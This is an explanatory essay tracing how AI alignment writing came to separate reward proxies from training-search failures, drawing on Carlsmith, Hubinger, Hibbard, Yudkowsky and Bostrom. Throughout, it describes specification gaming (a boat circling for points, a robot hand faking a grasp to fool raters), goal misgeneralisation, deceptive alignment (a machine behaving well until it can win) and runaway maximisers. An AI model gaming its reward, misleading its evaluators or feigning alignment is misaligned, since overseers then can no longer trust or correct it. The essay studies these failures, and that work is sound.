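# How AI alignment writing came to separate problems with proxies from problems with search

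## Two ways an AI system can end up pursuing the wrong thing

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. A system can end up competently pursuing something nobody wanted in two ways. Its designers may give it a goal that is a poor stand-in for what they want. Or they may test many candidate systems against a sound standard, keep the one that scores best, and end up with a system that has a goal of its own, which happened to produce good scores during testing.

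Writers of the early 2000s mostly did not separate these two worries. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) put them under separate headings, "Problems with proxies" and "Problems with search". In it, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assessed a six-step argument that advanced AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the chance at about 5 percent in April 2021 and above 10 percent a year later. Philosophers still dispute arguments of this kind, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the premises that sceptics find unconvincing. The distinction between the two problems does not depend on Carlsmith's forecast, and it applies equally well to a program that plays a video game.

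### Objectives, selection criteria and proxies

*Alignment report reviewer questions*, a document for people reviewing Carlsmith's report, defines objectives as "criteria used to evaluate possible actions, given predictions of their consequences". For example, someone planning a trip from New York to San Francisco uses a picture of the world to predict what buying each ticket would lead to, and picks the actions whose results rate well. Carlsmith attributes objectives to a machine when it does this, or does something close enough that treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour. The machine doesn't need to contain a written-out goal. By this standard, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has objectives, but a thermostat doesn't.

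An AI system can do a job badly without having the wrong objective. Carlsmith gives the example of a share-trading program that tries to make money but loses some because it misjudges a price. Its designers did not intend the loss, but its objective was not at fault. He uses "misaligned" only for behaviour that goes wrong because of the objective, and compares such behaviour to a heat-seeking missile homing in on the wrong target.

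Optimization means looking through a range of options for the ones that score well on some measure. Most current AI systems are products of it. Programmers do not write out the system's behaviour rule by rule. They set up a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and they choose a way of scoring what it does. A learning procedure then changes the numbers a little at a time, each time in the direction that improves the score. The usual procedure is gradient descent. The score is the selection criterion, since it settles which versions of the system survive. (Depending on the method, people call it a reward, a loss or a fitness.)

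Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a system selected in training for its high score isn't necessarily trying to get a high score. He made the argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, a podcast interview of July 2020. He pointed out that the scoring criterion is part of the training procedure and never enters the network. A good score shows only that the network behaved well on the cases that came up in training.

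A proxy is an objective that correlates with what the designers want but can diverge from it. Teachers who aim for high test scores are pursuing a proxy for education. This works up to a point, but if they push hard enough for scores, they drill their pupils on the test.

### The boat that never finished its race

Carlsmith's first example of a problem with proxies is a program that steers a boat in a racing game. Its trainers reward it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learns to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

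OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the original account, differs from the retelling in that the researchers used the existing score from the game CoastRunners instead of choosing to reward hitting targets. The game gives players points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed this score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

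This is easy to repair, and Carlsmith grants that such cases generally are when the system is weak and the range of situations is narrow. He worries about what happens as systems get better at optimizing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such cases from the AI company DeepMind, points out that a very good learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a slight error in the reward may do no harm until the algorithm improves. The same ability to find solutions that people would not think of makes AI useful. But a designer who cannot predict how the system will reach its objective will also struggle to predict when doing so will fail to serve the real aim.

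Less crude ways of scoring can fail too. Carlsmith counts hand-written goals, clicks, profits, human ratings and even instructions in plain English as possible proxies, because each may leave out information the system would need to behave as intended everywhere. Human ratings seem the most promising, since people can often recognise a good result they could not define, but they work only as long as the rater can follow what the system is doing. In one experiment cited by both Carlsmith and Krakovna et al., human evaluators rated a simulated robot hand on grasping an object. Because they rewarded what looked like grasping, the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

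### The maze and the green arrow

To illustrate problems with search, Carlsmith borrows a thought experiment from Hubinger. Designers use gradient descent to train a program to reach the exit of a maze. In every training maze, a green arrow happens to mark the exit. The program gets very good at reaching exits. When the designers put it in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it goes to the arrow instead of the exit.

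In the interview, Hubinger described three things that might happen when the program meets new, larger mazes in which the arrow is not at the exit. It might fail to find its way because what it learned works only on small mazes. It might find the exit. Or it might navigate skillfully to the arrow instead, in which case its ability has carried over to the new mazes but its objective has not. The last outcome worried him most, because a competent system with the wrong target can do more than an incompetent one. He stressed that this happens "not because the objective was wrong", since the designers wanted the program to reach the end of the maze and rewarded it for doing so.

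Carlsmith also gives the example of human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced creatures who care about sex, status and avoiding injury, and who use birth control. The closest he comes to an experiment is a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, which he describes second-hand from a book by Brian Christian and says he did not investigate. Simulated creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators, and became so attached to trees that, past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because starving after reproduction doesn't reduce a creature's number of offspring, so selection had little effect on the habit. The simulation does illustrate how selection can instil an attachment to trees where one might have expected an interest in survival, but it doesn't show creatures doing badly by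 the standard that selected them.

### The perfect-criterion test

Carlsmith concedes in passing that searching for systems that perform well by certain criteria can go wrong "even *if* those criteria fully capture the behavior we want". Although he doesn't present this as a test, it can be used as one to distinguish the boat from the maze. For any story of an AI system pursuing the wrong thing, we can ask whether the failure could still occur if the selection criterion had captured everything the designers wanted. If so, the story describes a problem with search; otherwise, it describes a problem with proxies.

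Suppose the boat's score had rewarded finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, along with anything else the researchers cared about. A boat that circles in a lagoon never finishes, so it would score near the bottom, and training would steer away from circling. We can conclude this without knowing what goes on inside the program. It may have something like an objective of getting points, or only a set of steering habits, but either way training favoured circling because it earned points.

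In the maze example, by contrast, the criterion is already perfect for a designer who wants only exits, and the failure still happens. A selection criterion scores only behaviour, and only on the cases that come up in training. Let S(a) be the total score of system *a* over all the training mazes. If systems *a* and *b* take the same path through every one of those mazes, then S(a) = S(b), even if *a* is pursuing the exit and *b* is pursuing the arrow. This holds for any scoring rule based only on behaviour. A more accurate rule therefore does not break the tie, and something other than the score has to determine which system the designers get.

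Carlsmith suggests several reasons training might favour a stand-in objective over the real one. The stand-in may be simpler, and so easier for training to find. In the interview, Hubinger illustrated this with a baby who stubs a toe. If evolution had made the baby care about spreading its DNA, it would have to work out how a sore toe affects its chances of having offspring decades later. Disliking pain takes much less work. He also warned against relying heavily on evolution as a comparison, because it is a different process from gradient descent. A stand-in may also give quicker feedback. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, reaching the real goal takes a long run of correct steps, and programs learn better with an added reward for encountering things they could not predict. Carlsmith also worries that many different objectives could give a sophisticated system a reason to behave well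 in training as a means to something else, while few consist in wanting to behave well for its own sake.

Carlsmith allows, however, that the top scorers might be the systems that do pursue the criterion itself, especially once they are sophisticated enough to understand it. Designers could also test for the failure by moving the arrow themselves, or learn to identify a system's objectives from its internal workings. The maze thought experiment shows only that such failures are possible, and Carlsmith calls their frequency "an open empirical question".

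The test has limits, because repairing the criterion stops the boat from circling but does not guarantee a good racer. A program trained on a perfect score could still pick up some odd objective that worked well on the training course. Carlsmith therefore calls the search problem an *additional* one. Designers face only the problem with proxies if they write a goal by hand, but they can face both problems if they train a system by its performance.

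The verdicts also depend on reading "criterion" narrowly, as the scoring rule alone. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" more broadly, to include the choice of training environment. In that sense, a set of mazes with the arrow always at the exit is itself a faulty specification, and the maze looks more like the boat race. This reading has some merit, since adding mazes with misplaced arrows might well fix the problem. But the narrow reading still marks a real difference in what the designers got wrong. They scored the wrong thing in the boat race, whereas in the maze they scored the right thing, but only on cases where a system that seeks the arrow does as well as one that seeks the exit.

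### Three kinds of search and two kinds of proxy

Both of Carlsmith's headings use words that have more than one meaning in this literature, and shifting between those meanings causes much confusion.

"Search" in his heading means training's search over possible systems, which are different settings of the network's numbers, ranked by the selection criterion. Later in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he contrasts this with how engineers build bridges and rockets, part by part, from principles they understand. People who find a working system by search may not know how it works.

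A finished system may also search over plans. A Go program, for example, considers possible moves and replies and picks the line that looks best, and people wrote that procedure by hand in the strongest Go programs of the 2010s. Such a planner can have a problem with proxies even if it was never trained. If its goal is badly worded, it will look for the plan that scores best on that wording. So a story about an AI that searches for plans may have nothing to do with "problems with search" in Carlsmith's sense.

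Training can also produce a network that runs a search of its own, though nobody wrote one into it. The maze-solver might have learned rules of thumb about turning left and right, or it might look over the whole maze, try out paths internally and choose one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) built their framework in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* around this kind of learned search. On Carlsmith's looser standard, the program has an objective if its behaviour fits the pattern of planning towards the arrow closely enough to be predictable on that basis, whether or not it runs a search.

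Carlsmith uses the word "proxy" in both passages. The CoastRunners score is a proxy that the designers supplied for what they wanted, while the green arrow is a proxy that the system acquired for the selection criterion. When he writes that "proxy goals" may be easier to learn, he means the acquired kind, which he discusses under the heading of search. A reader who takes every mention of a proxy as a sign of a problem with proxies will therefore misclassify the maze example. The two problems can also occur together. A boat program trained on the faulty game score could learn to pursue the colour green, as a proxy for a score that is itself a proxy for what the designers wanted.

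### Where Carlsmith got the distinction

Carlsmith cites earlier work for each of these ideas. In a footnote, he describes his discussion of search as "centrally inspired" by Hubinger and colleagues, but adds that he does not assume their specific set-up. On proxies, he cites a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that classifies the ways optimizing for a measure can break its link to the goal, effects known collectively as Goodhart's law. He credits Krakovna and colleagues for the point about ingenuity.

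The two headings draw on different papers, but the papers share some authors. Garrabrant co-wrote both the 2018 work on proxies and the 2019 work on learned optimization, and Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote both the learned-optimization paper and *Specification gaming*. The same small community was working on both problems and had come to treat them as distinct. The history below traces how writers came to separate the two problems, beginning with work from 2001 to 2008 that did not yet do so.

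## Early writing that did not yet separate the two, 2001 to 2008

In the early 2000s, the few people who argued about what goals a very intelligent machine should have did so mostly by email. One of their forums was SL4, a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky started. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky had called a machine with benevolent goals "Friendly", but the group had no settled terms for the different ways a machine could fail to be Friendly.

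### Smiles as values

In his 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving machines emotions instead of laws. First, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their innate values, so that they were rewarded for human happiness and punished for human unhappiness. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and act on their predictions.

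Yudkowsky attacked the plan on SL4 in May 2003, and Hibbard quoted him in a reply the next day, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). Yudkowsky wrote that a drug that made people look happy would satisfy such a machine, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He argued that the plan "will appear to work" as long as the machine cannot replace people with mannequins or calculates that it would lose the fight. In the second case, the machine could already be waiting until it could win. Writers later called this worry deceptive alignment.

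Under the perfect-criterion test, this version of the objection describes a problem with proxies. If the reward had captured everything Hibbard wanted, including that the happy creatures be real people leading good lives, mannequins would have earned nothing. The long period of good behaviour doesn't change this, because a faulty score can do no harm for years if the machine is too weak to exploit it.

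Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would plan for the long term rather than chase smiles as a reflex, using a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom and useful work. As an example, he said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But he presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound. A better model helps a machine predict what produces smiles, but it doesn't give the machine any reason to prefer one way of producing them to another.

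Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any "grounded" definition of values, one tied to things a machine can observe. This seems right, but it doesn't make the plan work, because if every observable sign of happiness can occur without happiness, every such definition has the same weakness. His better point was that the alternative, guidelines full of undefined value words, would leave a loophole for anyone who wanted to evade them.

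The argument resumed in 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure. This time he compared the plan to a story about tanks, which he told at greater length in *Magical Categories* (2008). He had never found a source for the story and acknowledged that it might not be true. In the story, researchers want a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They take 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set, and find that it sorts the other half perfectly. But it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

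Nobody in this story chose a bad target. Every label was correct, and the researchers really did want the network to agree with the labels. It resembles the maze with the green arrow, except that the network only sorts pictures and doesn't pursue anything. Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned about smiles in this way would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley-face, and whether a superintelligence built on it would fill the galaxy with them. (They would be tiny because more of them fit.)

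That galaxy can illustrate a problem with search or a problem with proxies, depending on which of Hibbard's two machines one considers. The recogniser learned the wrong thing from correct labels, which is how problems with search arise. The second machine takes the recogniser's output as its reward, and if it learns to pursue exactly what that reward measures, it has a problem with proxies. Neither man remarked that the same mistake could change category from one machine to the other.

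Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would read human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by molecular smiley-faces. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photos. He called this a general problem of supervised learning, which is learning from examples that people have labelled. While the machine is young, it cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so its trainers cannot label one as wrong. By the time it can make them, their disapproval comes too late. In his later *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to run the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human being.

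The most useful part of the exchange is Yudkowsky's distinction between discriminating two inputs and classifying them, which *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes at length from a second message. Any computer can discriminate between a smiling person and a smiley-face, since the two pictures contain different pixels, but the pictures alone do not determine whether it classifies both as smiles. If the researchers had wanted a network that could tell sunny days from cloudy ones, they could have used the same photos with the same labels and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

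Hibbard accepted the wording but not the conclusion. He argued that people agree a molecular smiley-face is not a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had given up hard-wired recognition. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that the machine keep learning what happiness is, with human agreement as the reward, while other processes learned to bring happiness about. This partly answers the tank story, because people can correct the recogniser as new cases come up. It helps less against a machine that can manufacture the agreement, for example with the tiny molecular speakers Yudkowsky suggested, which would chirp "Yes! Good job!"

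Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, but problems with proxies and problems with search can both be failures of friendliness. Hibbard also listed conditions that a fair test of his ideas should meet, which Yudkowsky compared to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. One condition was that the machine recognise human emotions as accurately as people do, which concerns how well it has learned. Others changed the target. The machine should assign dead people the lowest possible happiness, so that it had no motive to kill the unhappy, and it should combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason simply to increase their number.

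### Why humans do not serve their genes

On the last day of 2003, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked in an SL4 message why humans are not faithful servants of their genes. He pointed out that the birth rates of whole societies had fallen below replacement level at a time of unprecedented wealth, and asked what this meant for people who hoped to build a friendly intelligence greater than their own. He later republished the message as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*.

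Dai thought evolution had kept humans reproducing by two means. One was hard-wired desire, which birth control made easy to bypass. The other was beliefs, absorbed in childhood, that justify having children, especially belief in a God who wants people to be fertile. Since the printing press, rival ideas had been spreading too fast for those beliefs to keep up. He expected a superintelligence to bypass its own hard-wired desires just as easily, and thought it might find our reasons for being good to humans as silly as many people now find "fill the earth".

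The test can be applied to human evolution by treating natural selection as the designer. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and there is no further aim behind it, so the criterion is perfect by definition. Humans still came to want other things, which makes this a problem with search under the test.

That verdict fits only part of what Dai wrote, however. Birth control shows that wanting sex was never the same as wanting descendants. In his story about ideas, though, people start out with beliefs that favour reproduction and then lose them, so selection may have produced the right goal and later arguments displaced it. When he wrote about machines, he referred to desires and constraints "that we place on" them, which sounds more like designers building in a proxy by hand than like training that goes wrong.

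One commenter on the republished post doubted that ideas had much to do with the decline in human fertility, since fertility also falls among rodents kept at high density with plenty of food. Another replied that hunter-gatherers, whose whole families shared a single room, had less privacy than most city dwellers. If crowding were the cause, the decline would still show that behaviour shaped in one environment can fail in another, but it would no longer support the part about philosophy.

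In his remarks on the republished message, Dai wrote that it had gone mostly unnoticed and that he had largely forgotten it himself. He thought MIRI had probably reinvented the idea around 2016, and recalled hearing people there talk about inner and outer alignment and thinking it was new. He was reminded of the message by a LessWrong wiki page that cited it under "mesa-optimization", a term for one form of the search problem. Yet Dai described part of the message as the "reward hacking angle". Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to encourage, and it usually illustrates a problem with proxies. Dai and the wiki page therefore classified the message differently, even though the later terms were available by then.

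Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of the mismatch in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan. An animal that eats fat in autumn is more likely to survive the winter and breed in spring, but it cannot foresee this. It eats fat because the taste is immediately pleasant. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already liked. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution's criterion was "not faithfully transmitted" to the brains it produced.

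This is a purer case of the search problem than Dai's, since it requires no change in people's beliefs. But Yudkowsky blamed the outcome mainly on evolution's stupidity and did not present it as a warning about training machines. He thought a human engineer who had just invented a creature capable of planning would have replaced the old rewards with the single goal of reproducing, and included the facts about what serves that goal. The creature would then have had no desire to use condoms. He also supposed that another billion years of selection might turn humans into creatures that care only about reproducing.

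The engineer in this comparison can write a goal directly into a mind, whereas someone training a neural network can only adjust it from the outside according to how it scores. This makes the trainer's position look more like evolution's, though writers still disagree about how much more. In 2007 Yudkowsky described the mechanism of the search problem quite exactly, but presented it as a mistake that a competent engineer would not make.

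### The perfectly learned smile

*Magical Categories* returned to Hibbard's plan in August 2008 and added a calculation to the tank story. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept, in Yudkowsky's sense, sorts every possible picture into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each newly labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts. After 100 photos, 2^(2^65,536 − 100) concepts still fit all the labels. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in leaning towards some concepts over others, determines which of these it picks.

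The calculation shows that labels alone do not determine what a machine learns, but not that machines will tend to learn the wrong thing. Some later readers of the essay have objected that modern language models generally classify such cases as people would. Hibbard's position on recognition has held up better than Yudkowsky's criticism suggested it would. Other readers answered that a machine can recognize what people mean by a smile without having that as its goal.

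Some of the essay's cases cannot be sorted. Yudkowsky brings up Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long dispute. If a machine had learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks, it would have no basis for judging whether switching off her life support was murder, because no ancient Greek was ever in her condition. The perfect-criterion test gives no answer in a case like this, because the designers may not have decided what they want, and people who do decide often disagree.

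For designers who would rather describe a concept in words than teach it by example, Yudkowsky pointed to another of his essays, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (November 2007), on how hard such descriptions are to write. A machine that carries out a badly worded wish to the letter is about the simplest example of a problem with proxies. The machine needs no training, and its goal can be wrong only if the wish is worded wrongly.

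Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard's machine learns exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Even then, the machine behaves well only while it is too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies of them.

This reverses the perfect-criterion test, since Yudkowsky supposes that the learning is perfect and finds that the target was bad. The same essay contains the tank story, where the labels were right and the learning went wrong, so it described both problems 13 years before Carlsmith's report. Yudkowsky did not treat them as separate, because he described the real problem of Friendly AI as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good" to a machine. Under that description, a badly chosen message and a badly received one are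 much the same problem.

### What the paperclips were for

The best-known example from these years is a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips. In the version most people have heard, the machine is following an instruction to make paperclips. That is a problem with proxies, because the instruction left out other things its author wanted, such as a sensible limit on the number of paperclips and the survival of humanity.

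Yudkowsky rejects this version. According to the LessWrong wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, he has since stated that the humans in the example gave the machine some other goal, and that its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to us. In a tweet of December 2018, he described a superintelligence whose goal was effectively random and happened to be best satisfied, per gram, by tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip. Elsewhere he imagined a company trying to train a research system to do something like obey orders safely, and called the idea of a paperclip-factory AI a distortion of the original. On this account, a better instruction might not have helped, which makes the example a problem with search. This is why the new name refers to squiggles, which nobody would ask a machine to make.

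In *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (2023), a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter wondered why Yudkowsky had let a popular misreading of the paperclip example stand for a decade before correcting it in an unclear tweet. The revision history of the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that editors first credited the example to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally to a message from Yudkowsky to the Extropians mailing list. During these revisions, they also added the note about the intended lesson.

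The two earliest known texts to mention the paperclip example date from 2003. A participant in the LessWrong discussion traced Yudkowsky's claim to a message of 11 March. It mentions an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, but only in passing and without explaining the idea, so it lends little support to either reading. Bostrom presented his version that summer in a conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He had probably written it some months earlier, so the dates do not show who thought of the idea first. Yudkowsky believes he sent a still earlier message that included the molecular paperclips, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

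Bostrom first mentions paperclips to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives and could have a completely arbitrary goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who design the goal system so badly that the machine's top goal is making paperclips. Nobody in his paper runs a paperclip factory or asks for paperclips, so the popular version of the story differs from both Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's.

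The programmers in Bostrom's paperclip example could have written down the wrong goal, or built a system in which the goal came out wrong. The rest of the paper favours the first reading. Bostrom assumes that designers will specify the machine's original motivations, recommends giving it an explicit top goal, and doesn't discuss training. If the designers wrote the goal directly, getting it right would have prevented the disaster, and the example falls under problems with proxies. But the proxy is odd, because paperclips don't correlate with anything the programmers are likely to have wanted.

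Yudkowsky may well have meant in 2003 what he says he meant. His exchange with Hibbard shows that he was thinking about machines that slip out of their designers' control, although his objection there was to the target. But neither surviving text describes a machine that was given one goal and acquired another, so his account of the original lesson depends on what he said later. The wiki page does not fully reflect his correction, since it still lists a machine that maximises smiles as a proxy for human happiness under "Similar thought experiments".

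## Unforeseen maxima and edge instantiation

In the mid-2010s Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave names to the kind of failure that Yudkowsky had predicted for Hibbard's smile-seeking machine. The broadest term is "perverse instantiation", from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It happens when a superintelligence finds a way to satisfy its goal that violates its programmers' intentions. If the goal is to make us smile, the machine might paralyse our faces into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. And if they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it might put electrodes in our pleasure centres.

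Yudkowsky described two narrower ideas, the unforeseen maximum and edge instantiation, on Arbital. According to LessWrong, which later took over its pages, Arbital was a would-be successor to Wikipedia that ended in 2017. Both terms probably date from 2015 or early 2016. The site's page about itself, Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), dates from 30 March 2015, and Yudkowsky's page on edge instantiation already mentioned unforeseen maxima when he last edited it on 12 March 2016. An older draft in LessWrong's revision history has "unforeseen optimum" instead.

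### The option nobody thought of

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* defines the term with a case in which a designer proposes giving an AI a goal U, expecting some pleasant option X to score highest on U. But the designer did not imagine another option, X′, which scores higher on U and is less pleasant.

A more formal version adds V, the designer's own standard of what is good. The designer considers a limited set of plans and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected score on U. It also looks good by V. The AI searches a larger set, which contains π₁ but also a plan π₀ that the designer never considered. The designer is in trouble if both of these hold:

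- E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]
- E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

Here E[U | π] is the expected score on U if the AI follows plan π, and ≪ means "is much less than". The first condition makes the AI choose π₀ over π₁, and the second makes this a bad outcome for the designer.

By the perfect-criterion test, an unforeseen maximum is a problem with proxies, because the two conditions in the definition contradict each other if U is the same as V. The first would make π₀ better than π₁ by the designer's standard, and the second would make it much worse. A system that pursued V might still surprise its designer, but it could not fail in this way.

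Arbital's example comes from a talk that AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep improving how well it compressed its sensory data. Compressing data means finding patterns that allow a shorter description, and Schmidhuber thought an AI with this goal would do science and make art. In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead build devices that encrypt long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key.

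To see why this scores so well, suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the stream looks random and takes about a million bits to store. Once the AI has the key, it can store only the key and a short rule for regenerating the stream. It has gained nearly a million bits of compression from data with nothing in it to understand, and it can repeat this as fast as its hardware allows, which raises its score much faster than doing science would.

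Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber didn't think of this because people looking for ways to achieve a goal automatically look for ways they would like. Encrypting zeros is weird and worthless to us, so it doesn't come to mind. Some people may also resist the objection after hearing it, because the goal they proposed is noble and they would like it to be enough.

### Why the faces are so small

An unforeseen maximum can be ordinary. A teacher who sets a homework problem may not foresee that a student will copy the answer from the back of the book, but there is nothing extreme about copying it. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky also expected that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the maximum would lie at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. It would look to us like a very unnatural example of what we asked for, or not an example at all.

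He illustrated this with the tiny smiling faces. Suppose a machine turns a fixed volume of matter into identical faces of diameter *d*. Each face's volume is proportional to *d*³, so the number of faces is proportional to 1/*d*³. Halving the diameter gives 8 times as many faces. Reducing it from 10 centimetres, a little smaller than a human face, to 10 nanometres, the size of a large molecule, divides the diameter by ten million and multiplies the number of faces by 10²¹. Nothing in the goal favours larger faces, so the machine keeps shrinking them until anything smaller would no longer count as a smile.

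Maximising the number of smiles pushes a machine towards the smallest things that count as smiles, because it can make more of them. Ambiguity alone would not have this effect. A machine that picked at random among the many things that count as smiles might well pick something odd, but nothing would push it towards the smallest.

Yudkowsky credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with the general point that an optimizer tends to set the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. One of Yudkowsky's examples is that maximising human safety would drive human freedom to zero. To see why, suppose a society can have any amounts of safety *s* and freedom *f* that add up to 100. A machine that maximises *s* will choose *s* = 100 and *f* = 0.

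Including freedom in the goal isn't necessarily enough to fix this. If the machine maximises *s* + 0.9*f*, it still chooses no freedom, because each unit of freedom replaces a unit of safety and adds slightly less to the total. The designers also have to make the goal reflect that a little freedom matters a lot when there is hardly any. If the machine maximises √*s* + √*f*, for instance, it chooses 50 of each.

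Russell's point doesn't apply to every variable that the designers leave out. The machine makes the faces extremely small because larger faces would use matter that could go into making more of them. If faces of every colour took the same resources to make, the machine would have no reason to choose an extreme colour. So the worry is about things we value that compete with the goal for resources such as space, energy or time. For a machine powerful enough to use all the matter within its reach, those would include nearly everything we value, but a weaker or more confined machine might leave a great deal alone.

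A reader of the Arbital page asked whether unforeseen maxima and edge instantiation were really different. They are, because the first concerns what the designers failed to imagine and the second concerns where high scores tend to lie. For the same reason, one isn't perfectly nested inside the other. Yudkowsky foresaw the tiny faces, and a designer who foresaw them and went ahead anyway would still get a galaxy filled with them.

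### Filling the cauldron

Yudkowsky's other main example is based on the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and then can't make it stop. Someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use about four buckets of water, and the AI floods the workplace.

In the simplest version, the goal gives a higher score for more water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, so four thousand buckets score higher than four. The mistake is obvious, and the example is interesting because of what happens when the designer tries to repair it.

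The designer first forbids the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total, which is enough for a job that needs 40 kilograms of water. But the AI can stay within its limit by building a machine that builds more machines, which then flood the room. Yudkowsky called this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a designer rules out the best-scoring plan, the next best is often a similar plan that the new rule doesn't cover.

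The designer then removes the reward for extra water. The AI now scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 if it doesn't, so a flood earns no more than a full cauldron. But the AI can't be certain of success, because a bucket might leak or somebody might take the water out again. Its expected score is its probability of success, so it will build helpers that keep refilling the cauldron if they raise that probability from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent.

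The gain is only 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the goal also included a penalty of 0.001 for flooding the room, the AI would not flood it. But the designer would have to think of floods beforehand, and of everything else the AI might damage to gain another 0.0009.

Bostrom had already made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*. A machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made a million, so it might keep using more resources to check. He classified this as "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine turns large parts of the world into equipment for its goal, rather than as perverse instantiation. Yudkowsky's scheme therefore groups some cases that Bostrom kept separate.

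As a last fix, the designer could build a satisficer, an AI that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 and doesn't look for a better one. It would accept adding four buckets and shutting down, but it would also accept flooding the room, and the threshold doesn't determine which it chooses. Yudkowsky supposes that one of the routines proposing plans saves disk space by proposing those with shorter instructions. If the instructions for flooding the room are shorter, that routine will propose them. The satisficer might also build a second AI that does maximise, since that plan could meet the threshold too.

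This last step is weaker than the others. The yes-or-no goal gives the AI a reason to build helpers, but nothing about the satisficer makes a flood more likely than four buckets unless some routine favours it. Yudkowsky shows that satisficing does not guarantee safety, but not how often it would fail. A flood would also not be the maximum of the satisficer's goal, so it would fit his own definition of edge instantiation only loosely.

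### Four premises

The case for expecting trouble of this kind from advanced AI depends on roughly four premises:

1. Being intelligent does not by itself give a system good goals.
2. What people value is too complicated to write down in a short formula.
3. An advanced AI will search strongly for high scores, among more options than its designers can check.
4. Simple patches will not fix the problem.

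The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If it were false, a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out what it ought to do and abandon a badly chosen goal. Yudkowsky needs only a modest version here, that a system can maximise a formula without caring what the people who wrote it meant.

The second is necessary because if a designer could write down V completely, the plan that maximized it would be the best one, however extreme. Arbital compares looking for a simple U that matches V to looking for a 1,000-byte program that prints roughly the text of *Hamlet*, which we shouldn't expect to exist.

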